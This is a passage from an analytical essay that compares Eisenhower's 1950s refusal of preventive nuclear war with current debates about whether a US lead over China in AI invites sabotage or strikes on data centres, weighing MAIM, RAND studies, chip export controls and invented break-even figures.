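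The State Department had tried to put this warning into policy in December 1954, but the final paper left it out. In NSC 5440, the Planning Board similarly judged that fear of general war would probably not stop Moscow from acting against Western moves it considered an imminent threat, and that a series of moves might lead to a war neither side had intended.

Targeting only cities would have eased the problem. At the 1958 meeting General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, asked whether the United States would be satisfied with a deterrent that could destroy only a hundred Soviet cities, if the Soviets were told this in advance. Such a force would have been little use for a disarming strike and so less alarming before a war, but it would have committed the United States to killing enormous numbers of civilians if war came. American planners never settled for it. In *Hope Springs Eternal*,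 a study of how nuclear rivals view their own vulnerability, Milne (2017) finds that neither superpower ever firmly accepted that it could not escape destruction in a nuclear war. Both kept looking for weapons or strategies that would make such a war more tolerable.

### Authority given in advance

Nuclear forces that survived a Soviet attack could not retaliate if nobody was left to give the order. Eisenhower therefore authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without his direct order in some emergencies, a practice known as predelegation. It made an attack on Washington less attractive to Moscow and reduced the pressure to strike first, since retaliation no longer depended on the president's survival. It also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

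According to The President and the Bomb, the principle was in place by 1956, when the policy paper NSC 5602/1 let the president decide what authority to delegate in advance. A February 1957 draft, described on the same site in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president at once. Eisenhower approved the authorisation in May 1957, but officials worked on the detailed instructions until late 1959, and he kept revising them into 1960.

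*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces these revisions. In June 1958 Eisenhower said that giving a local commander the authority to use nuclear weapons "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Dulles worried that the allies would find out and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces.

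The main rules, as the National Security Archive summarises them from documents declassified in 1998, depended on where an attack took place:

| Situation | What a commander could do without the president |
|---|---|
| Soviet bombers approaching, or a submarine about to launch missiles at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the air or at sea |
| Soviet attack on the United States, with the president out of reach | SAC's commander could order an attack on Soviet territory |
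| Major attack on American forces overseas, with the president out of reach or no time to ask | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |

SAC's commander could not act on a massing of Soviet bombers, the kind of evidence LeMay had described to Sprague. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, his emergency procedure applied only once a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", and officers had to confirm the attack by set methods.

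The rules for Europe were looser. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If a Soviet army had overrun the American troops in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had accepted something close to this in December 1954. According to the White House record of his views, he thought governments would have to leave NATO's supreme commander some discretion to respond to a full-scale attack before they had finished consulting.

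Eisenhower wanted to keep a battle in Europe from automatically becoming an attack on the Soviet Union, and his rules limited what a general could do alone. But the war plan his administration completed in 1960, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, worked against that aim by giving a president little choice except a very large attack. It called for massive use of nuclear weapons at the start of a war, and the president could order this on warning of a Soviet attack as well as in retaliation.

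### Threats over the Taiwan Strait

Eisenhower came closest to using this force against China, which shelled Quemoy and other Nationalist-held islands in 1954 and 1955. In December 1954 he told the National Security Council that Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek understood that the United States would not go to war over these islands. But in March 1955 Dulles and Eisenhower both suggested in public that the United States might use nuclear weapons in a war there, and Eisenhower said he saw no reason to treat them differently from bullets against strictly military targets. That spring he also refused his advisers' requests to attack China first.

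The shelling died down after China offered talks in April. The threats may have contributed, but China had other reasons to stop, including a wish to reassure its Asian neighbours.

Shelling resumed in August 1958, and some American commanders planned to answer a blockade with nuclear strikes on China. Declassified Air Force documents, reported in the New York Sun, show that Eisenhower overruled them. The fuller Associated Press text, *Eisenhower overruled nuke attack against China in '58* (2008), adds that he would have warned China with conventional bombs before authorising nuclear ones, so he had postponed the nuclear decision without ruling it out.

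These threats were compatible with the ban on preventive war, because Eisenhower made them to stop an attack rather than to halt the growth of Chinese power. But they helped produce the kind of outcome that advocates of prevention feared. China began its nuclear weapons programme in early 1955, during the first crisis, partly because of American threats, and tested a bomb in 1964.

### The forecasts and the events

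The debates of 1953 to 1958 produced several predictions that later events put to the test.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1953: endless readiness would drive the United States to war or dictatorship | The contest lasted until 1991 without either |
| Radford, 1954: a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States only reacted | Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin in November 1958, but there was no war |
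| Planning Board, 1954: no deliberate Soviet war within five years, but more local pressure after atomic plenty | Largely correct |
| Planning Board, 1954: a Soviet intercontinental missile by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | The first were ready around 1960 |
| Dulles, 1954: growing nationalism in Eastern Europe and independence in China | China broke with Moscow openly in the early 1960s; Eastern Europe stayed under Soviet control until 1989 |
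| Wilson, 1954: Communism would eventually destroy itself | The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the Communist Party still rules China |
| Dulles, 1958: NATO allies would accept American nuclear strategy for only a year or two more | NATO kept it formally until 1967, and the alliance survived |

Radford was nearly right about the date but wrong about the consequence he feared most, that Soviet leaders would no longer be afraid of general war once they had enough bombs. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. The United States was still well ahead in 1960, so Radford's theory had arguably not yet been properly tested. But by the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, and the Soviet Union still did not force a war.

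Dulles was right about China, but this did not bring the safety he had hoped for. In 1962 Khrushchev could still send nuclear missiles to Cuba without asking China or the governments of Eastern Europe. Wilson's forecast had no date, so almost any later collapse would have confirmed it.

Eisenhower's September memorandum made a forecast that had led him to write about starting a war. The forecast proved wrong, partly because of his policy. Sprague recalled that American military spending fell from about 14 percent of national output during the Korean War to around 9 percent in 1957, a level the country could sustain without the controls that Eisenhower had feared.

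### Berlin and Cuba

The threat of massive retaliation was least credible in West Berlin, where it was also most needed. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and McElroy had said at the 1958 meeting that the Soviets could take it faster than they could take Turkey. That November Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave. Their troops there could not have held the city, so its defence depended on Khrushchev believing that an attack might lead to general war. The dispute continued until 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall and American and Soviet tanks faced each other across it.

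The Cuban crisis of October 1962 was more dangerous. President John Kennedy blockaded the island after American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles there. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later reported that the president had put the chance of war between one in three and even. Crew members of one Soviet submarine have said that their captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships were forcing the submarine to surface, and that another officer helped dissuade him.

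Preble and Ruiz argue from this crisis and three others that leaders found nuclear superiority irrelevant or even a source of dangerous pressure. They are replying to the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who holds that the stronger side can run greater risks and so tends to get its way. If Preble and Ruiz are right, the lead the United States was losing in 1954 was less useful than the Joint Chiefs supposed, and there was less reason to fight before it was gone. The loss was more serious if Kroenig is right, although Kennedy's concession over Turkey suggests that even a very large lead did not let him dictate terms.

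Both crises count against Eisenhower's refusal, because a successful preventive war might have avoided them. In 1962, a few decisions by tired people could have led to a war far worse than one in 1954. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the 1962 crisis alone was risky enough to pass the 0.30 threshold in the first invented case of the break-even rule, which counted only American losses. Most historians think his estimate was too high.

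### How far does the outcome vindicate the decision?

The Cold War ended without the war that the advocates of prevention expected. This shows that any advocates who thought such a war inevitable were wrong, but it is weaker evidence against those who thought it only likely.

Under the break-even rule, a strike in the first invented case made sense if the risk of a later war was above about 1.8 percent a year for twenty years. At exactly that risk, there was still a 70 percent chance of twenty peaceful years. Counting Soviet and allied losses as well raised the threshold to about 7 percent a year, which left a 23 percent chance of twenty peaceful years.

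An observer in 1955 who gave equal odds to a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and one of 1.8 percent should have been only about 57 percent confident in the lower figure after twenty years of peace. If he had instead given equal odds to 0.5 percent and 7 percent, he should have reached about 79 percent. The long peace is therefore quite strong evidence against the 7 percent risk that could have justified war to someone who counted everyone's deaths, but only slight evidence against the 1.8 percent risk that might have persuaded a planner who cared only about Americans.

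The calculation treats the risk as the same every year, when most of it probably fell in a few weeks of 1961 and 1962. It also credits Eisenhower with other people's decisions. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each have chosen differently in October 1962, and a nuclear war that month would have made Eisenhower's 1954 refusal look like a disastrous mistake, although it would not have changed what he knew when he refused.

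Eisenhower's refusal is better judged on what he knew than on how it turned out. In 1954 he had good evidence that a strike would kill tens of millions of people and might fail to disarm the Soviet Union, but he could only guess whether war would come later. He could also reconsider each year while the American lead lasted. The refusal was sound on that evidence, even if the chance of a later war was considerably higher than the peaceful outcome suggests.

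Eastern Europeans lived under Soviet domination for another 35 years, and an advocate of early war could fairly count that against Eisenhower's policy. But many of them would have died in such a war, since American analysts in 1955 expected the planned offensive to kill 60 million people across the whole Soviet bloc.

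## Does a lead in AI create the same temptation to strike?

Advocates of early war in 1954 expected a large shift in power and had a rough date for it. They saw no way for the Soviet Union to bind itself to restraint, and they believed a strike could stop the shift. Their argument relied on these four conditions, and experts disagree about how far any of them holds for the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI).

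The direction of attack may also differ. In 1954 the United States, which was ahead, considered attacking the Soviet Union, which was catching up. Much of the writing about AI instead describes a state that is behind sabotaging the leader before the leader gains a lasting advantage.

### Who would attack whom

Because of the commitment problem, a state has a motive for preventive war when it expects its position to get worse. Whether the leader or the follower has that motive depends on whether the lead tends to shrink or grow. American officials in 1954 expected their lead to shrink, since a few hundred Soviet bombs could cancel the benefit of a much larger American stockpile. A lead in AI may shrink too, because rivals copy methods and find other chips. But it could grow if the leader's AI systems speed up its own research, and the follower would then have the motive to strike.

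Writers on the subject usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for either.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They judged war unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In 1954, too, the state considering an attack was the one with the lead. A plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows what it stands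 to lose and may expect its new systems to help it win, whereas a follower would have to attack a stronger opponent over a technology that does not exist yet.

A leader might also attack a follower that was about to overtake it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered American intervention of this kind in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). The summary advises the government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. According to press accounts, the full text says Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive ones, if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI. The OECD's incident database entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the recommendation as widely criticised and reckless, but the entry's text is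 AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of how people reacted. The proposal is closer to a contingency plan than to the Advance Study Group's idea of deliberately bringing on a war.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

The best-known argument about followers attacking leaders is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

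1. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate all the others, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded.
3. They could do this fairly easily, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.
4. Each state knows this, so none makes an all-out bid for superintelligence.

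Hendrycks and his co-authors named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack while its rival is still developing its AI, rather than to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the threat fails and the state carries it out, it is making a preventive attack. The Eisenhower administration ruled out the more violent versions of this in January 1955.

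Michael Mazarr of RAND makes this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls MAIM compelling but wants to replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), also from RAND, develops a version of resilience. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Eisenhower made a similar choice when he accepted atomic plenty and built forces for it.

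Other critics accept more of the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, while a race would speed them up. But it warns that AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage no longer works. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats mutual threats of sabotage as one of four possible futures and judges it unacceptably risky.

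It is also unclear what should trigger the sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that no single threshold gives supremacy to the first state to cross it. Supremacy depends on the size of the gap, so if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, the United States is unlikely to be able to disempower China. A rival's small lead may not justify an attack, but by the time the lead is large, the rival may be too strong to stop.

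Hendrycks and his co-authors have partial answers. They present physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. They also say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, so rejecting it as a doctrine would not remove the danger. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available. It is reasonable to say the danger already exists, because a frightened government could sabotage a rival without any doctrine. But this doesn't show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace, because governments can be tempted to sabotage rivals even when the sabotage is too unpredictable to deter anyone.

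The two sides disagree most sharply about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. MAIM works only if they are, whereas the RAND analysis recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker would gain less by striking. In the Cold War, protecting the bombers reduced the pressure to strike first because it protected each side's ability to retaliate. But protecting an AI project also protects what the rival fears, so hardening a data centre could discourage an attack and still make the rival more anxious to stop the work some other way.

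### The conditions for a preventive attack

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND analysis at length. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. Burdette and Demelash identify four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
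- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Leaders must also believe that force can stop the shift without starting a general war that would be as bad as the shift itself. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

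All four variables have to favour an attack at once, which helps explain why the estimated probability of war is low. If each had an even chance of doing so, and they were independent, all four would favour an attack only about 6 percent of the time. But they are probably linked. A president who expects explosive growth is also likely to expect a lasting advantage for the winner, and may conclude that conflict is inevitable.

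RAND saw signs of this temptation in a series of exercises on how the US government might respond to the development of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Players risk nothing, so their choices are a poor guide to what a president would do, but they show how much a response can depend on whether people believe in a first-mover advantage.

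### Would AGI be decisive?

It is far from settled that a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. James Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem underlies much of the theory of preventive war, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. In an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not make possible a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state, or a perfect defence against its missiles. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

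In 1955 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group found that even 5 percent of Soviet aircraft could do terrible damage. If Fearon is right, an AI lead would not solve that problem. He is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine a society from within. Neither danger gives a leading state much reason to bomb its main rival.

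Fearon's argument is about nuclear weapons, and a state can lose a great deal without losing a nuclear war. AGI might still give a state a large economic or conventional military advantage, which it could use to make demands. But CNAS expects that the state would have to work to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost compared with other options, and the attempt might sometimes fail.

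Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government might attack because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if no AI system could take the deterrent away. American officers in 1954, by contrast, were interpreting an actual explosion.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The newest reports put the best Chinese models roughly half a year behind the best American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a late 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It suggested that the gap might widen to nine months because the United States was tightening access to chips and American companies were making their models harder to copy, but that is a projection,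 so the estimate of six to seven months is the better figure.

Epoch AI also tracks the gap over time, with an index that combines many tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute measured it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two other estimates compare test scores instead of dates. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) covers one from Stanford University, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

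| Reported in | Comparison | How far China trails |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models from each country since 2023 | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 |
| NDTV | Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed frontier models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| The Next Web | Best models from each country, April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Mint | LiveBench scores after DeepSeek's September 2026 release | 3 percent (81.1 against 83.4) |
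| Tom's Hardware | Artificial Analysis index, late 2026 | 28 percent (47 points against 65) |

The percentages vary so much because the tests differ in difficulty. The best models get similar scores on tests they do well on, and harder tests show larger gaps between them. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its index in ways that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

Estimates in months have a different weakness. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a new Chinese model rarely has an American counterpart with the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimate therefore depends on which American model an analyst chooses for comparison. The gap looks too long when counted from the next weaker model and too short when counted from the next stronger one. Fitting smooth lines to the scores avoids some of this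 error.

All these figures compare only models that companies have released. They leave out the supply of computing power and what either country's armed forces can do with AI, so they are poor measures of military strength. Rankings also change quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by September.

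### Months instead of years

The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and a two-stage hydrogen device three years before. Officials had time to study a preventive war, argue about it and return to it the following year. Project Control alone took about nine months to go from its first staff work to a briefing for the Air Force's top commanders. That is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese AI models. A government that studied an attack at the same pace might find that its rival had already built the systems it was worried about.

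A lead of a few months is also hard to use. Armed forces take years to buy equipment and train people to use it, so the AI model that gave a country its advantage could be out of date before it reached many units. In that case, the leader loses less when its rival catches up, and the rival has less to fear until then.

This changes if AI begins to speed up AI research sharply. Suppose the leader improves its systems by one unit a month and is seven months, or seven units, ahead. It then builds a system that makes its research ten times faster. In the seven months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader gains 70 units. It is still seven months ahead, but its lead in ability is ten times as large. People who expect such an acceleration can therefore regard a short lead as decisive, while people who expect steady progress see it as temporary. We cannot tell from current measurements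 which group is right, because they cover only progress so far.

Reports do not clearly show which country is losing ground in AI. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap shrank from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in the autumn, which would put the United States in the same position as in 1954. But Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies might be falling behind, which would give China more reason to worry. In 1954, by contrast, both supporters and opponents of an early war agreed that the American advantage was shrinking.

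The AI race also lacks a known date of danger. Intelligence papers had named 1954 or 1957 as the year of danger from the Soviet Union, and the United States could detect a Soviet nuclear test from a distance. CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders being able to observe it. Experts disagree about whether this uncertainty makes an attack more likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the abstract of an English-language paper on preventive action, argues that the unknowns could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from running great risks against a danger of unclear size. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, expects a long period of ambiguity to cause the most miscalculation and thinks faster, more open progress might be safer. But Miles Brundage sees speed itself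 as the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

### Promises and other ways to slow a rival

An agreement would remove much of the motive for an attack if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is especially hard to check because military and civilian systems are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could instead enforce standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Such standards would help show what an AI system was for, but would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's civilian research.

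The United States can slow its rival without attacking, by limiting access to advanced chips, an option that the advocates of war in 1954 thought they lacked. Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had delayed releases because it had less access to the chips. But Robert Lea, who led the Bloomberg study, thought that Chinese companies were finding ways round the restrictions. If the controls work, American leaders have less reason to use force, but Chinese leaders might have more, as Japan's did under the American oil embargo before Pearl Harbor.

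### From sabotage to war

The argument in 1954 was mostly about a large atomic attack. A state that wanted to stop an AI programme would have a wider choice:

| Action | What the attacker might do | What it could achieve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Recruit insiders, damage equipment or kill researchers | A delay, perhaps without revealing who caused it | Exposure, and similar attacks in return |
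| Cyber sabotage | Corrupt a training run, or shut down power or cooling | A delay until the victim repairs the damage | The victim may see it as the start of something larger |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy buildings and chips with missiles or drones | A longer delay | Retaliation for an open attack on the victim's territory |
| War | Fight the rival's armed forces as well | An end to the programme, if the attacker wins | Nuclear war |

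Mueller notes that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. This weakens deterrence by punishment, because attackers who expect to stay hidden do not expect to be punished. A missile strike on a data centre would be much easier to trace.

Strikes on data centres have already happened. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a third commercial site, in Bahrain, was hit. Vogt and Kollars, in *Data Center Warfare* (2026), write that Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack in February, and they expect the largest new AI sites to become high-value targets. The strikes show that cheap weapons can reach such buildings. They are much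 weaker evidence about a peacetime attack on a country with nuclear weapons, because a war had already begun and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain had any.

Destroying a data centre also would not necessarily stop the shift in power. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy elsewhere. The leading Chinese open-weight models are already on computers around the world, beyond the reach of any strike. An attacker could interrupt work on the next model, but would need to act before the owner finished training it and made copies. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other Asian countries, so a strike limited to China would miss some of the computing power they use, and a wider one would mean attacking third countries. Strategic Air Command had a similar problem with the emergency airfields that its plans left out.

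The break-even rule shows why the smaller actions are the more tempting ones. By that rule, acting costs less than waiting if it lowers the chance of a later war by more than L1/L2, the cost of acting divided by the cost of that war. Suppose a later war would cost 50 points. The figures are again invented:

| Action | Cost of acting (L1) | How far it must lower the chance of later war |
|---|---|---|
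| Covert sabotage that stays covert | 1 | More than 2 percentage points |
| The same sabotage, with a 10 percent chance of starting a 50-point war | 6 | More than 12 percentage points |
| A limited war | 10 | More than 20 percentage points |
| A nuclear war | 50 | No reduction is large enough |

If the sabotage remained secret and contained, it would be worth trying even for a small benefit. A one-in-ten chance of escalation makes the benefit needed to justify the sabotage six times as large. A government could easily misjudge that chance, because it depends on how the rival interprets the attack. Sabotage that delays a rival by only a few months may barely lower the chance of a later war, and the attacker might have to repeat it, risking escalation each time.

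## Which of Eisenhower's reasons hold for a state that leads in AI?

Between 1953 and 1955, Eisenhower and Dulles relied on six main reasons for refusing preventive war or measures close to it. Some apply better than others to the United States in late 2026, when it leads China in AI.

| Reason | In 1954 | For the United States as the leader in AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Some Soviet bombers would probably have got through | China can already hit American cities with nuclear missiles | Stronger |
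| Effectiveness | The Air Force could not find every bomber and bomb | Data centres are easy to find, but copies, methods and people would survive | Unclear |
| Half measures | Pressure on Eastern Europe would have left Soviet bombs untouched | Chip controls slow the feared capability itself | Weaker |
| Allies | American bombers needed allied bases | America's own AI chips come mostly from Taiwan | Stronger |
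| Morality and law | A strike would have killed tens of millions | An attack might kill few people but would still be aggression | Weaker |
| Patience | Deterrence could last for decades | Superintelligence might or might not end deterrence | Unclear |

### Cost

In 1955 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's figures implied that even if only 1 percent of Soviet bombers survived an American strike, about nine bombs might hit the United States. China today is much better placed to retaliate than the Soviet Union was then, because it has nuclear missiles on land and in submarines that can reach American cities. Its arsenal is far smaller than the American or Russian one, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026), but a small force is enough to deter an attack if part of it would survive.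 The same article quotes the American, Chinese and Russian leaders' declaration of 19 November 2026 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

China probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over the destruction of a few buildings, which makes the consequences of a limited attack harder to estimate than those of war in 1954. But China could attack American data centres in return, and the leader in AI has more to lose. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. If each country destroyed half of the other's data centres, the United States would keep its relative lead but lose much more than China.

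### Effectiveness

In 1954, SAC's planners knew where the Soviet airfields were but not where the bombers would be on the day of an attack. Large data centres, by contrast, cannot move, and their power lines and cooling equipment make them hard to hide. The best real-world evidence of what an attack can do to them comes from Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and power cuts, and that fighting the fires caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies run several data centres in each region so one can take over from another. But according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Iran put two of the three in the United Arab Emirates out of action at once, and the usual backup plans failed. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months.

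Damage that takes months to repair at one site would delay the whole country by less than that. An analyst who modelled attacks on American and Chinese computing power found that destroying as much as 90 percent of a country's AI chips would delay its progress very little, because so many new chips arrive every year. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 100 units of computing power and the total doubles every year. If an attack destroys 90 units but does not affect the supply of new chips, the country would have 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400.

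| Time after the attack | Units without an attack | Units after an attack | How far behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | About 11 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | About 5 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | About 3 months |

The 90 lost units matter less each year because new deliveries are so much larger. To cause a lasting delay, the attacker would have to stop the deliveries as well. Ten or fewer factories make and package the most advanced chips, and in the analyst's model, attacking them caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacking data centres alone. But attacking the factories works best early, when a government has the least evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence. By the time the evidence is good, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

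The victim could also concentrate what it had left on one project. Suppose one company has 30 of a country's 100 units, and an attack destroys 60. If the government then gives that company 90 percent of the surviving 40, the company has 36 units. Other AI users would suffer, but the project the attacker feared most would have more than it had before the attack.

Much of an AI programme would survive the loss of every chip. The owner can keep copies of its trained models elsewhere, competitors have published many of the methods, and the researchers would still know how to do the work. An attacker could try to kill the researchers, but that would raise the moral objection that attacking only buildings was meant to avoid.

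In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never gained more than three years, even when the attacker kept destroying new data centres as they opened. This result is only a rough guide because it depends on guesses about how quickly AI will improve and how much it will speed up its own development. For comparison, American analysts in 1955 expected that US attacks on the Soviet atomic industry would stop most bomb production for one year.

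A short delay may be worth very little. If the risk of a later war is 2 percent a year once China has caught up, a two-year delay removes about 4 percentage points of risk. By the break-even thresholds for a later war counted as a loss of 50 points, this reduction would justify only sabotage that stayed secret.

An attack on an AI programme would hit its targets more reliably than a strike on the Soviet Union would have in 1954, but it is unclear whether the resulting delay would last long enough to matter. The delay would be worth more if the leading state used it to negotiate a lasting agreement or finish a decisive project of its own.

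### Half measures

In 1954 Dulles concluded that pressure short of war would not reduce Soviet nuclear strength. American controls on chip exports are a much more effective form of pressure, because AI companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run their models. Restricting chips therefore directly limits the capability that the United States fears.

The controls appear to be working for now. Chan testified that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the American lead would therefore remain if the controls ended.

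Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably "many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying that the policy works. The low orders also show the weakness of the controls, since China is using the time to replace American chips. President Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell.

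On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close another gap, which lets Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them. American policy is therefore to keep China some distance behind rather than to stop it.

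Sabotage varies more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes insiders tampering with trained models, with training data or with the factories that make chips. These reach the rival's capability to very different degrees:

| Measure | What it reaches | What it leaves alone | Does it pass Dulles's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | New computing power in China | Chips already installed, and Chinese chip factories | Yes, until China can replace the chips |
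| Limits on renting chips abroad | Computing power outside China | Computing power inside China | Partly |
| Corrupting a training run | One new model | Earlier models, chips and staff | Barely |
| Damaging chip factories | Future computing power | Chips already installed, models and staff | Yes, while the damage lasts |

Dulles also thought serious pressure on the Soviet bloc would lead to general war. The chip controls have not had that effect so far. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. But President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Beijing has treated the controls as a trade dispute, though it might react differently if it came to believe they would decide which country got superintelligence.

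Dulles's argument is therefore weaker against chip controls than it was against the pressure the Joint Chiefs wanted in 1954. A government worried about a rival's AI can slow that rival down without attacking, which also removes one of the main reasons to attack.

### Allies

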